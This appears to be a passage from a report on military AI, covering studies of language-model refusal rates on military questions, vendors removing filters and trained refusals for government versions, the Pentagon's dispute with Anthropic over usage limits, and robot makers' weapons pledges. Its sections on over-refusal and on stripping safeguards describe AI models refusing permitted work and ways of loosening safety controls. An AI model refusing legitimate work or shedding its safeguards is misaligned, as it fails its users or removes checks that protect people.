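The design of the quiz explains much of the difference. Johns and colleagues used language models to draft the questions, then reviewed them by hand to keep out violent wording that could set off safety filters. The models also only had to choose A, B or C. Choosing the correct rule on civilian deaths doesn't help anyone plan an attack, but a full answer to a soldier's question about explosives might. Models were willing to discuss the laws of war in the quiz, but many refused the veterans' questions about some of the work those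 laws permit. The cyber-defence figure of 12.2% is closer to a rate for everyday use, because the students wrote their requests to get a job done and the requests were not selected for difficulty.

All three studies used models that companies have since replaced. Campbell and colleagues tested models from 2024. The newest models that FitzGerald and colleagues tested included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which are now well behind GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. There appear to be no published results for the current models on any of these tests. Some refusals persist, however. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* reported in September 2026 that the consumer version of ChatGPT would not help rank targets for drone strikes.

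### What refusals and wrong answers cost

A staff officer whose question is refused may lose ten minutes looking up the answer in a manual. The consequences could be much worse on patrol, where a soldier who asks how insurgents hide roadside bombs may have no manual and no time. Johns and colleagues argue that even rare refusals matter because they tend to fall on serious subjects, such as when a unit may open fire or how it must treat prisoners. This pattern is uncertain because each model refused at most nine times.

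A wrong answer can be worse than a refusal because the user may act on it. GPT-5 Mini refused nothing in the doctrine quiz, but got almost 6% of the questions wrong. If each answer saves an officer ten minutes and six in every hundred are wrong, a hundred answers save 1,000 minutes and are worth having only if the average mistake wastes less than about 167 minutes. A mistake about which fuel form to use might waste less than that, but one about whether a unit may fire on a building could kill people.

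Refusing requests because they resemble harmful ones also does little to prevent the most serious mistakes. A request to plan a strike on a naval depot reads the same whether the building is a depot or, like the one in Minab, a girls' school. A model would need recent information about the building to tell the difference, and if it had that information, it could warn the planners instead of refusing to help.

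None of the three studies measured how often models refuse requests that they should refuse. A model that answered everything would have the best possible refusal rate in all three, even if it helped an officer plan a massacre. If ten of 1,000 requests were unlawful, a model that refused 5% of the lawful requests and 90% of the unlawful ones would cause about 50 needless delays and block nine of the unlawful requests. If each delay lasted ten minutes, the army would lose about eight hours of staff time, which seems a small loss. A model that refused 95% of the lawful requests would cause about 940 delays, and officers would soon stop using it.

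The right refusal rate therefore depends on the job, and a single rate for a whole army would suit few of its users. In its AI strategy of January 2026, the Pentagon judged that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment". Albergotti (2026) reports in *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth jabs Anthropic over safety policies* that some people at Anthropic feared instead that the military would trust the models too much and somebody would die as a result.

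Johns and colleagues suggest a separate program that checks a model's answers against military doctrine and refers doubtful ones to a person. This would bring back something like Arkin's governor. The checker would also make mistakes, but an army could test and correct it without retraining the main model.

### Versions for government customers

A supplier can reduce refusals by changing the filters around a model or the model itself. Filters are separate programs that check requests and responses while the model runs. FitzGerald and colleagues think that filters probably caused the blank responses in their test, and that a supplier could fairly easily remove them for a military customer. Without them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 might have answered up to 59.4% of the veterans' questions instead of 46.6%. The refusals it learned in training would remain, and changing those usually takes more work and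 requires access to the model. The Decoder's *Anthropic still won't give the Pentagon unrestricted access to its AI models* (2026) notes that the Pentagon would probably need Anthropic's own engineers to make such changes. The owner of Winfield's robot, by contrast, could disconnect the consequence engine.

Anthropic has changed both the refusals and the filters for its government customers. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* states that these models "refuse less" when they handle classified information. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, describes how the filters differ. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can step in when they detect harmful activity, while the safeguard in Claude Gov cannot block anything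 and only records a risk score that Anthropic cannot see. The U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ran into refusals in 2025 because it was using the commercial version, and Anthropic then worked with the agency to fix the problem.

Google's arrangement is less clear. Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon for defense works*, citing The Information, reports that Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. According to The Straits Times, Google told Bloomberg that the deal involved no custom work or model development. Both accounts could be true if Google changes only the filters. But Albergotti (2026), in *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*, reported that Google and xAI had already removed some restrictions from the models themselves under an earlier agreement.

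OpenAI says it has kept its safeguards. In February 2026 it put the ordinary version of ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot platform, where the chatbot could still refuse requests. Later that month OpenAI agreed to supply models for classified networks. Its *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) states that the company will not provide "guardrails off" models and will run its own safety software. However, according to The Decoder, a government official told Axios that OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to drop the guardrails that apply to ordinary users.

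A contract document that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit describes "OpenAI Mission Models" for national security work with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says the document was a draft and that the company rejected the wording. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation. The Pentagon now says that no active contract with OpenAI contains the phrase. Whichever account is right, the Pentagon evidently wanted fewer refusals. The document does not specify which requests the models should stop refusing, so the phrase could cover anything from questions about captured weapons to help with choosing targets.

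None of the four companies appears to have published refusal rates for the government versions of its models. A fair comparison would give the commercial and government versions of each model the same lawful and unlawful requests. This would show whether the companies had mainly reduced refusals of lawful requests or had also made the models more likely to comply with unlawful ones.

### Specialist military models

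An army can also buy a model from a specialist such as EdgeRunner, but training a model on military material doesn't necessarily stop it from refusing. The company built EdgeRunner 20B from an open OpenAI model that refused 97.0% of the veterans' questions, and the military version refused 96.7%. EdgeRunner Medium, which it built from a model by the French company Mistral, refused only 33.8%. FitzGerald and colleagues did not report a result for the original Mistral model, so the lower refusal rate may be due more to the choice of starting model than to the military training.

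Some developers remove refusals from open models, which anyone can download and modify. FitzGerald and colleagues want closed military models that never refuse. Such a model would help a soldier who needs an answer about roadside bombs. But armies expect soldiers to refuse clearly unlawful orders, and a model without refusals would follow those orders unless something else stopped it.

So far, the Pentagon seems to have responded to refusals more by asking for different versions of language models than by giving up on them. Anthropic told the court that, outside the negotiations over limits on use, its government customers had only praised Claude's performance. The Pentagon can ask for changes because it is a very large customer, but a small police force would probably have to accept the commercial model's refusals or find an open model without them.

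## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on use

Anthropic gave the Pentagon a version of Claude that refuses less, but its usage policy still prohibited fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded a contract without those limits. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. The dispute is the most direct recent test of whether an armed force will buy a product with limits set by its maker.

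The weapons limit is much milder than Asimov's First Law, because it lets Claude help soldiers fight and excludes only weapons that attack without human involvement. But it is stricter than American policy, since Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons that pass its reviews.

### A product the Pentagon already used

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon began using Claude Gov in March 2025. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the usage policy for Pentagon work always contained both limits. The policy allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, and RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) adds weapons development to the list. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and its records contain no mention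 of a supply chain risk from the company before the dispute escalated.

The limits were purely contractual. Anthropic cannot see what soldiers ask Claude Gov, and it cannot alter the model or switch it off after delivery. If an officer had used Claude Gov to choose a drone's targets, the model might have refused because of its training, but the usage policy would not have prevented this use, and Anthropic could only have objected afterwards, if it had found out.

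### From the January memo to the break

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on the GenAI.mil chatbot platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses" by the department and its contractors. Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept the limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this demand general policy on 9 January 2026. In the AI strategy memo, where he accepted "imperfect alignment" for the sake of speed, he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into every Pentagon contract for AI services. The order came under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism".

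The remaining disagreement was about uses that American law permits but Anthropic does not. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI makes forms of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. Suppose an agency lawfully obtains the location records of a million people, and an analyst needs an hour to review each person's. The job would occupy 500 analysts for a year, so the agency would have to choose whom to watch, whereas with a capable model it could watch everyone.

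The distrust grew after an Anthropic executive asked a Pentagon software contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Media reports mentioned by RedState identify the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. The court record doesn't show whether the executive was worried about the law, morality or Claude's ability to do the work. Anthropic did nothing to stop the use, and Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to it.

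Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an account the government does not dispute, he called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude endangers the armed forces and the second that they need it.

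Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade companies that do business with the military to have "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed so broad a ban.

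Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March, relying on a four-page memo written the day before by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, who was also negotiating the contract. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received its notice, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft and wrote that the two sides were "very close". On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from its systems within 180 days.

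### The government's case

The government argues that officials, not a private company, should decide which lawful operations the military carries out. MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting* quotes Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, who wrote that authority over the military belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Congress and the courts can check officials' decisions, while the people who write a company's usage policy are unelected.

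Michael also objected that Anthropic wanted an "approval role" in operations. He based this on a meeting on 4 December 2025 at which, he said, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a limit. If a missile were ten minutes away and it took four minutes to reach an executive who could agree, the military would lose 40% of its time to respond. This is a strong objection to any limit that depends on a phone call. But Judge Rita Lin, who heard the case in San Francisco, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

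Government lawyers also told Lin that AI models are too large and opaque for the Pentagon to test as it would hardware, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). If a model wrongly refused one request in 10,000, a thousand tests would have a 90% chance of missing the fault, which might then appear in battle and lead to deaths. This is a good reason for caution about Claude, but it applies equally to competitors' models, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than they were in this respect.

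### Anthropic's case

Amodei told Michael that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that a mistake could have grave consequences. He presented the limits as advice from the people who knew how the model fails, and denied that he was second-guessing how the Pentagon conducts operations. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Anthropic's limits are based on more than the reliability of its models. It told the court that giving up the limits would contradict its deeply held values. If reliability were the only issue, Anthropic and the Pentagon could agree on a test and lift the limit on weapons once a model passed it. Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance is mainly about rights, and a better model would not resolve that objection because it would make the surveillance more effective.

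Anthropic also complained that the government had punished it for speaking. It accepted that the Pentagon could buy from someone else, but it challenged the label, which the government normally reserves for firms with ties to foreign adversaries, and the attempt to cut it off from other customers. Some of its best evidence came from Michael's memo, where he wrote that the risk had grown as the company became "increasingly hostile" in the press. The government replied that it would have reached the same decision if Anthropic had rejected the contract without commenting publicly.

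### Two laws and two results

Hegseth based the designation on Section 3252, which is part of the law that governs the armed forces, and on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), which covers purchasing across the federal government. Anthropic challenged the use of each law in a different court on 9 March. The legal site Lawfare identified only one earlier public use of these powers, in September 2025, so the courts had little precedent to follow. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* sets out FASCSA's wording, which differs from Section 3252's in a few important words.

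| | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 2010 | 2018 |
| Who creates the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington |
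| Must the supplier have a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the government, 2–1, 25 September |

On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction that suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's ban on commercial activity and the Section 3252 designation. The injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Claude. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the FASCSA designation because it was reluctant to manage how the military obtains AI during a war. Anthropic could therefore sell to civilian agencies while the cases continued, but contractors could not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

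Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She read Section 3252 as aimed at covert acts such as hacking, and did not think Anthropic had become an adversary by openly insisting on a contract term. She also found that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech and had given it no chance to respond beforehand.

The government's account of the danger had also changed during the case. In a declaration of 17 March, Michael said Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later, after Anthropic had explained that it had no access to the installed model, he discussed only the risk from future versions. Lin took this shift as a sign that the stated reasons were a pretext.

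Anthropic had brought the FASCSA case directly to the D.C. Circuit, so the court was not reviewing Lin's decision. MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reports that the government reminded the court of this difference on 3 September. At the May hearing, two of the three judges, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, had asked whether they could legally second-guess Hegseth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

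### How a refusal became a supply chain risk

Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Rao joined. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Anthropic trains Claude to decline certain tasks. To "manipulate" a product can simply mean to control how it works, so this training counts as manipulation, even if Anthropic has what Katsas called "noble intentions".
2. Claude had already refused some requests from government users, and there had been a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed a military operation overseas.
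3. Anthropic could train a future model to enforce the limits in its contract. A defence system that relied on that model might then "fail to engage".
4. FASCSA requires only that the defense secretary's finding of risk be reasonable, and judges should defer to him on national security. His fear that a model might stop working during an operation met that standard.

The appeals court's opinion called the prospect of models "shutting down unexpectedly" deeply sobering (quoted in Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Under this reasoning, the military can drop a supplier before a model's refusal causes a death.

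The evidence in the second step is thin. The government stressed refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had not been using Claude Gov. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that, on the overseas operation, the appeals court relied on evidence that Anthropic had claimed a breach of its terms. Lin described the same episode as a question from one executive, followed by Amodei's assurance that the company had no objection.

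The third step is more persuasive. A buyer who sees a limit in a supplier's contract has reason to wonder whether the next model will refuse the same tasks. The Pentagon tests each new version of Claude before deploying it. This lowers the risk but cannot remove it, because tests can miss rare refusals.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress passed FASCSA to stop threats such as foreign sabotage and did not have in mind an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. She warned that a contractor would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being declared a threat to national security. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress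 had described the threats it was worried about.

The majority's definition could cover many suppliers, because every major AI company trains its models to refuse some requests. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a critical commentary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, asks whether a logistics company that won't send staff into a war zone without protection would also be a supply chain risk. The Pentagon would still have to find a danger to national security for each designation. But a supplier that wants to avoid the label now has a reason to set fewer limits on use, even if the Pentagon never uses the law again.

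The courts also disagreed about whether the same events showed retaliation for Anthropic's speech. Lin saw the attacks on Anthropic's rhetoric and ideology as evidence that they did. The D.C. Circuit found that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic rejected an essential contract term. If the appeals court is right, a company can freely criticise military AI as long as it sells the military what it asks for.

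### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to hear the case again, before the same three judges or the full court. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports the company's argument that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could apply to every government contractor. The company also renewed its complaints about retaliation and the lack of a hearing before the designation.

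*Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026) reports that former national security officials, including former CIA director Leon Panetta, and Catholic theologians supported the request on 20 October. According to its summary, the supporters argued that Anthropic's position strengthens America's lead in AI and accords with Catholic teaching. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists earlier briefs for the company from retired senior officers, former secretaries of the armed services, and employees of OpenAI and Google. These briefs show that people with military experience disagree about the limits, but not what serving officers want, and few of them could say so in court.

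A think tank aligned with Trump backed the Pentagon in a brief of 10 November, citing Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of advanced AI against the company (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). On 18 November the government asked the court to refuse the rehearing, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

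The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. Full courts seldom agree to rehear a case, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, considers a rehearing likely because this court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work within hours of the break with Anthropic. The extracts it published allow the Pentagon to use its models for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulations or Pentagon policy require human control. This limit is weaker than Anthropic's because Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each target. OpenAI says that its models will run only in the cloud, not on the weapons, and that later changes to the rules will not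 loosen the contract. Amodei, whose company competes with OpenAI, dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff.

Neither Google nor xAI has published its contract terms. The Information reported that Google's contract permits any lawful government purpose and gives Google no veto over lawful operations, although it states that the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Axios reported that xAI accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified systems.

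The Pentagon could therefore get what it wanted from three other suppliers, as the argument against adoption predicts. Yet it was willing to sign contracts that mention autonomous weapons and surveillance. It seems to have objected less to the subject of Anthropic's limits than to the possibility that they could forbid something lawful. Under the OpenAI and Google terms, as far as outsiders can tell, the government's own rules determine what is allowed.

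### What the dispute cost Anthropic

Anthropic stood to lose far more money if customers left for fear of the government than if it lost its Pentagon contract, which was worth up to $200 million. More than 100 businesses contacted it, worried about the designation, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its civilian work for the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told Lin that the full set of measures could cost it 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and several billion dollars of its total revenue for 2026. It made this estimate to persuade a court, and the injunction prevented most of the measures from taking full effect.

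The FASCSA designation still affects contractors. Those whose contracts include the relevant clauses may have to identify where they use Anthropic's products in government work and stop using them if the Pentagon tells them to. The contract may determine whether this includes office tasks such as payroll. Steptoe noted in October that the Pentagon had not yet posted the formal exclusion order it needs to apply the ban broadly. A cautious contractor might drop Claude altogether to avoid the inconvenience of running one model for Pentagon work and another for everything else.

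The dispute did not seem to deter investors much. Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, the most ever raised in a stock market listing, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. That is about 400 times the ceiling of the Pentagon contract. The shares sold at $83 and closed the first day at $97.17. By the next morning they had fallen to about $88. Michael again called the company a supply chain risk on television, but the price had begun to fall before he spoke.

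This suggests that a large AI company can withstand losing a military customer, but it does not show that the limits attracted anyone. Most of Anthropic's customers will never build weapons or conduct mass surveillance, so neither limit affects them. A firm that sold only to armed forces would have been far worse off.

### Whether the limits drove the buyer away

The Pentagon used Claude Gov for almost a year under both limits, although Singer's argument implies that an army will not want a product whose maker restricts the harm it can do. In the negotiations Anthropic offered fewer restrictions than before. The Pentagon, however, changed its policy, and after 9 January it did not accept exclusions of any kind from any supplier.

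The Pentagon also did not show that the two limits had made Claude less useful. Its main examples were refusals at a public health agency and a question about an operation that went ahead anyway. It objected to the possibility that a company might one day refuse. A limit that does not hinder daily use can therefore still lose a sale if the buyer thinks someone else controls it. An army might more readily accept the same limit in its own regulations, where it could grant exceptions or change the rule.

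Politics makes it hard to judge how much this mattered. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", and Hegseth attacked its ideology as well as its terms. A supplier with a better relationship with the administration might have kept some of the limits, or lost the contract without being officially labelled a risk. The D.C. Circuit's ruling does not settle the question, because the judges asked whether Hegseth's fear was reasonable, not whether Claude would actually fail.

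One of the two limits, the ban on surveillance, protects privacy, so even a complete record of the negotiations would be only partly about preventing physical harm. Michael's complaints in November were about weapons, but they did not match the terms the courts described. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him telling CNBC that Anthropic forbids using its software for battlefield management and weapons development. According to RedState, Anthropic had allowed weapons development. Michael may have been referring to the commercial terms, or to contractors who use the ordinary version of Claude.

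The Pentagon's conduct suggests that a supplier's limits matter less when its product is hard to replace. CNBC reported that the Pentagon used Claude to support operations in the war with Iran after the negotiations collapsed. In May, Michael described Anthropic's Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding and repairing software vulnerabilities, as "a separate national security moment" for the whole government to handle. When he was asked in November whether the Pentagon still used Claude, he ruled out its use in "war activities" and in work on the Pentagon's supply chain, but did not say that all use had stopped.

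## Robot makers that refuse to arm their machines

Anthropic set its limits in contracts with particular customers. Some robot makers have instead promised the public that they will not build certain weapons, or will not arm their machines for anyone. These promises count against Sawyer's claim that businesses never voluntarily adopt fundamental safeguards, although a company that had no weapons business gives up little by making one.

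### The pledges of 2014, 2018 and 2022

Clearpath Robotics, a Canadian maker of unmanned vehicles that then had 56 employees, is thought to have been the first company to pledge not to develop killer robots. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Company pledges it won't develop killer robots* (2014) reproduces Clearpath's open letter, which defines killer robots as systems "where a human does not make the final decision" to take potentially lethal action. Clearpath, which already worked for the Canadian and American defence departments, promised to keep supplying armed forces with autonomous systems, especially for logistics, reconnaissance, and search and rescue, but admitted that having military customers made it risky to speak out.

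The Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) attracted far more signatures. Its signatories promise not to develop, make, trade or use lethal autonomous weapons, and not to support anyone who does. Over 160 companies and organisations had signed by July 2018, including Clearpath and Google DeepMind. Elon Musk had also signed, and his company xAI later accepted the Pentagon's "all lawful use" terms.

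In October 2022 six companies published an open letter against arming robots that anyone can buy. They were Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Boston Dynamics, Clearpath, Open Robotics and the Chinese company Unitree (Robotics and Automation News, 2022). In Boston Dynamics' *An Open Letter to the Robotics Industry and our Communities*, they promise that "we will not weaponize our advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" and that they will not support others who do so. They were reacting partly to homemade weapons. That July a video had shown a Unitree robot dog firing a gun, which a Russian hoverbike maker had reportedly fitted (Air Force Times, 2022).

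| Pledge | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Clearpath, 2014 | Making armed robots that kill without a human decision | Unarmed military robots, and armed ones that a person controls |
| Future of Life Institute, 2018 | Any part in lethal autonomous weapons | Remote-controlled weapons, and other military AI |
| Six robot makers, 2022 | Arming their own general-purpose robots, even under remote control | Unarmed military sales, and robots designed as weapons |

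A robot dog with a remote-controlled rifle would break only the 2022 pledge. A purpose-built tank that chose its own targets would break the other two pledges but arguably not the 2022 one, which also accepts "existing technologies" that governments use to defend themselves. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots objected that Hyundai, which owns Boston Dynamics, develops tanks and unmanned weapons through another subsidiary (Fortune, 2022). None of the three pledges includes penalties or inspections.

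### Armed robot dogs

Unitree's robots have since appeared with guns in Chinese military exercises. Aktuálně.cz's *Robopsi s puškami vpadnou do domu jako první* dates their first appearance to a 2024 joint exercise with Cambodia, and Martina's Reuters report *How US military funding propelled China's robot dogs* (2026) describes state television footage of an armed robot accompanying troops.

This does not prove that Unitree broke its pledge. An army can buy a robot dog through a dealer and bolt on a rifle, and the company's founder, Wang Xingxing, has repeatedly denied working with the military. But the signatories also promised to review customers' plans "when possible". Aktuálně.cz reports that the American analytics firm Kharon traced Unitree's sales to nearly 30 Chinese universities, many with links to military research. NDTV's *How China Leveraged US Funding To Turn Robot Dogs Into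 $9 Billion* puts Unitree's 2025 sales of four-legged robots at more than 18,000. Checking the buyer of each robot for half an hour would take 9,000 hours, or about a year's work for five full-time employees, which a company that size could afford.

*China's newest robotic wolf climbs rocks, and carries heavy loads* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that an armed version of Unitree's AS2-W was used in military drills in or near Mongolia some weeks before the model's public launch. If accurate, this would be more awkward for Unitree. An army could hardly have bought an unreleased robot from a dealer, which would suggest that Unitree supplied it directly, but a single report is not enough to establish that.

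In June 2026 the Pentagon added Unitree to its list of Chinese military companies, which limits the American military's future use of Unitree's technology. The company maintains that its robots are for civilian use.

Other armed robot dogs come from companies that never signed, so an army that wants one does not need a signatory's help. Ghost Robotics of Philadelphia, which supplies American special forces, let a gun maker show a rifle on one of its robots at an army trade fair in 2021. China South Industries Group, a state arms maker, produces the 70 kg Robot Wolf, which carries the same rifle as the soldiers beside it. Global Times' *AI-enabled robotic mastiff unveiled at military expo* (2026) describes another Chinese model that can carry machine guns.

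### Humanoids for the armed forces

Foundation Future Industries, an American start-up, markets humanoid robots as future soldiers. Antena 3's *În doi ani, 50.000 de roboți ar putea înlocui o parte* reported in December 2025 that the company planned to make about 50,000 of its Phantom robots by the end of 2027, including 10,000 in 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *Forget Robot Workers, This Company Wants to Build Soldiers*, it had deployed about ten by September 2026, and its chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, conceded that the earlier targets were "pretty ambitious".

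Its Pentagon contracts, worth about $24 million, pay for research and trials rather than a fleet of robots. DonanımHaber's *Savaş alanında yeni dönem* reports that the company sent two Phantoms to Ukraine in February 2026 to test them in logistics and reconnaissance, and that tests with weapons may begin in 2027. 24 Канал's *США планують масово виробляти гуманоїдних роботів, які підуть попереду солдатів* adds that a person would have to confirm any use of a weapon. Armed humanoids are still mostly a sales pitch, but it shows that some robot makers see military work as an opportunity rather than a threat to their reputation.

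### Google's weapons policy

Google made a broad promise not to build weapons and later withdrew it. In 2017 the company began work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify people and vehicles in drone footage. In 2018 about 4,000 employees, roughly 5% of the workforce, signed a letter asking Google to stay out of "the business of war", and about a dozen resigned.

That June, Google told staff that it would not renew the contract. It then published AI principles that ruled out weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". The principles still allowed other military work, such as cybersecurity and training. In October, Google dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said that it could not be sure the work would fit its principles and that it lacked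 some of the required security certifications, so it might not have won the contract even without the principles.

Google removed its promises on weapons and surveillance on 4 February 2025. In a blog post, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, cited a global competition for leadership in AI. They argued that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security. In its new principles, Google instead promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights.

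By then Google had more to gain from military work. Maven was reportedly worth about $9 million at first, while Google's July 2025 AI contract with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million. The timing does not prove that money changed the policy, but it shows that a promise can become more expensive to keep after a company makes it. Hassabis and Google DeepMind had also signed the 2018 pledge, according to the Future of Life Institute. That pledge has no expiry date, so they presumably remain committed to it, though Google's own policy no longer contains an equivalent.

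### If one company refuses, will another supply?

A common argument against refusing is that the army will simply buy from someone else. How far this is true depends on how good the substitute is, what it costs and when it arrives. If the army's budget is fixed, the share of the original capability that it still gets is roughly

*share* = *q* × (*p*₀ / *p*₁) × (1 − *d* / *T*)

- *q* is the substitute's usefulness compared with the original.
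- *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the prices of the original and the substitute.
- *d* is the delay before the substitute arrives.
- *T* is the period over which the army wants to use the robots.

Suppose an army has $75 million for armed robot dogs over five years. Aktuálně.cz gives the price of Boston Dynamics' robot dog, Spot, as $75,000, so the money would buy 1,000. If Boston Dynamics refuses, the result depends on the alternative:

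| Substitute | Usefulness | Price | Delay | Share of capability kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rival | 100% | $75,000 | None | 100% |
| Equal rival, not ready yet | 100% | $75,000 | 1 year | 80% |
| Somewhat worse rival | 80% | $100,000 | 1 year | 48% |
| Much worse rival | 50% | $150,000 | 2 years | 15% |
| Very cheap rival | 20% | $1,600 | None | 940% |

The last row uses the price of Unitree's Go2. Even if a Go2 were only a fifth as useful as a Spot, the same money would buy more than nine times the capability. The formula exaggerates this advantage, because 47 cheap robots need more operators than one expensive one. Still, Boston Dynamics' refusal can hardly hold back an army that can buy from Unitree. The Pentagon has fewer options, because it has restricted its use of Unitree's technology, and NDTV describes Ghost Robotics' production as small and costly by comparison. The same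 refusal could therefore matter more to the American army than to the Chinese one.

Substitutes also appear faster when the underlying research is public. Martina reports that Unitree based its most successful robot dogs on research the US Army had paid for. The researchers published it openly, so no company could have kept the design from an army by refusing to sell.

The effect of a refusal also depends on who else has refused. If three suppliers charge the same price and their robots score 100, 95 and 50 for usefulness, the army loses 5 points when the best supplier refuses and another 45 when the second does too. A pledge signed by most of the capable suppliers can therefore have a much larger effect than the same promise from one of them, but a single company that breaks the pledge can undo most of that effect.

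Project Maven continued after Google left, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, became its main software supplier. By 2025 the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract was about $1.3 billion. Nobody outside the programme knows how long Google's departure delayed it, but if the delay was six months out of ten years and the replacement was just as good, the Pentagon lost 5% of the benefit.

Hassabis and Manyika's argument about democracies differs from the replacement argument, though the two are easy to confuse. When Google left Maven, the work went to another American company, not to China. A refusal reduces what the army can do, and so helps a rival country, only to the extent that the substitute is worse, slower or more expensive. A company therefore can't consistently claim both that its refusal would make no difference and that it would endanger the country.

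Even if others will build a weapon anyway, someone might still refuse to build it to avoid taking part in the killing. That reason does not depend on whether the refusal changes the outcome.

### Commercial reasons to refuse

Boston Dynamics most often cites public trust as its reason for refusing to arm its robots. In a 2020 Associated Press interview carried by NDTV, Michael Perry, then its vice-president for business development, said the key goal was "to make sure people trust robots". The company had also turned down a customer who wanted its Spot robot for a haunted house. It still welcomes police and military customers who want to use its robots to inspect bombs or search collapsed buildings.

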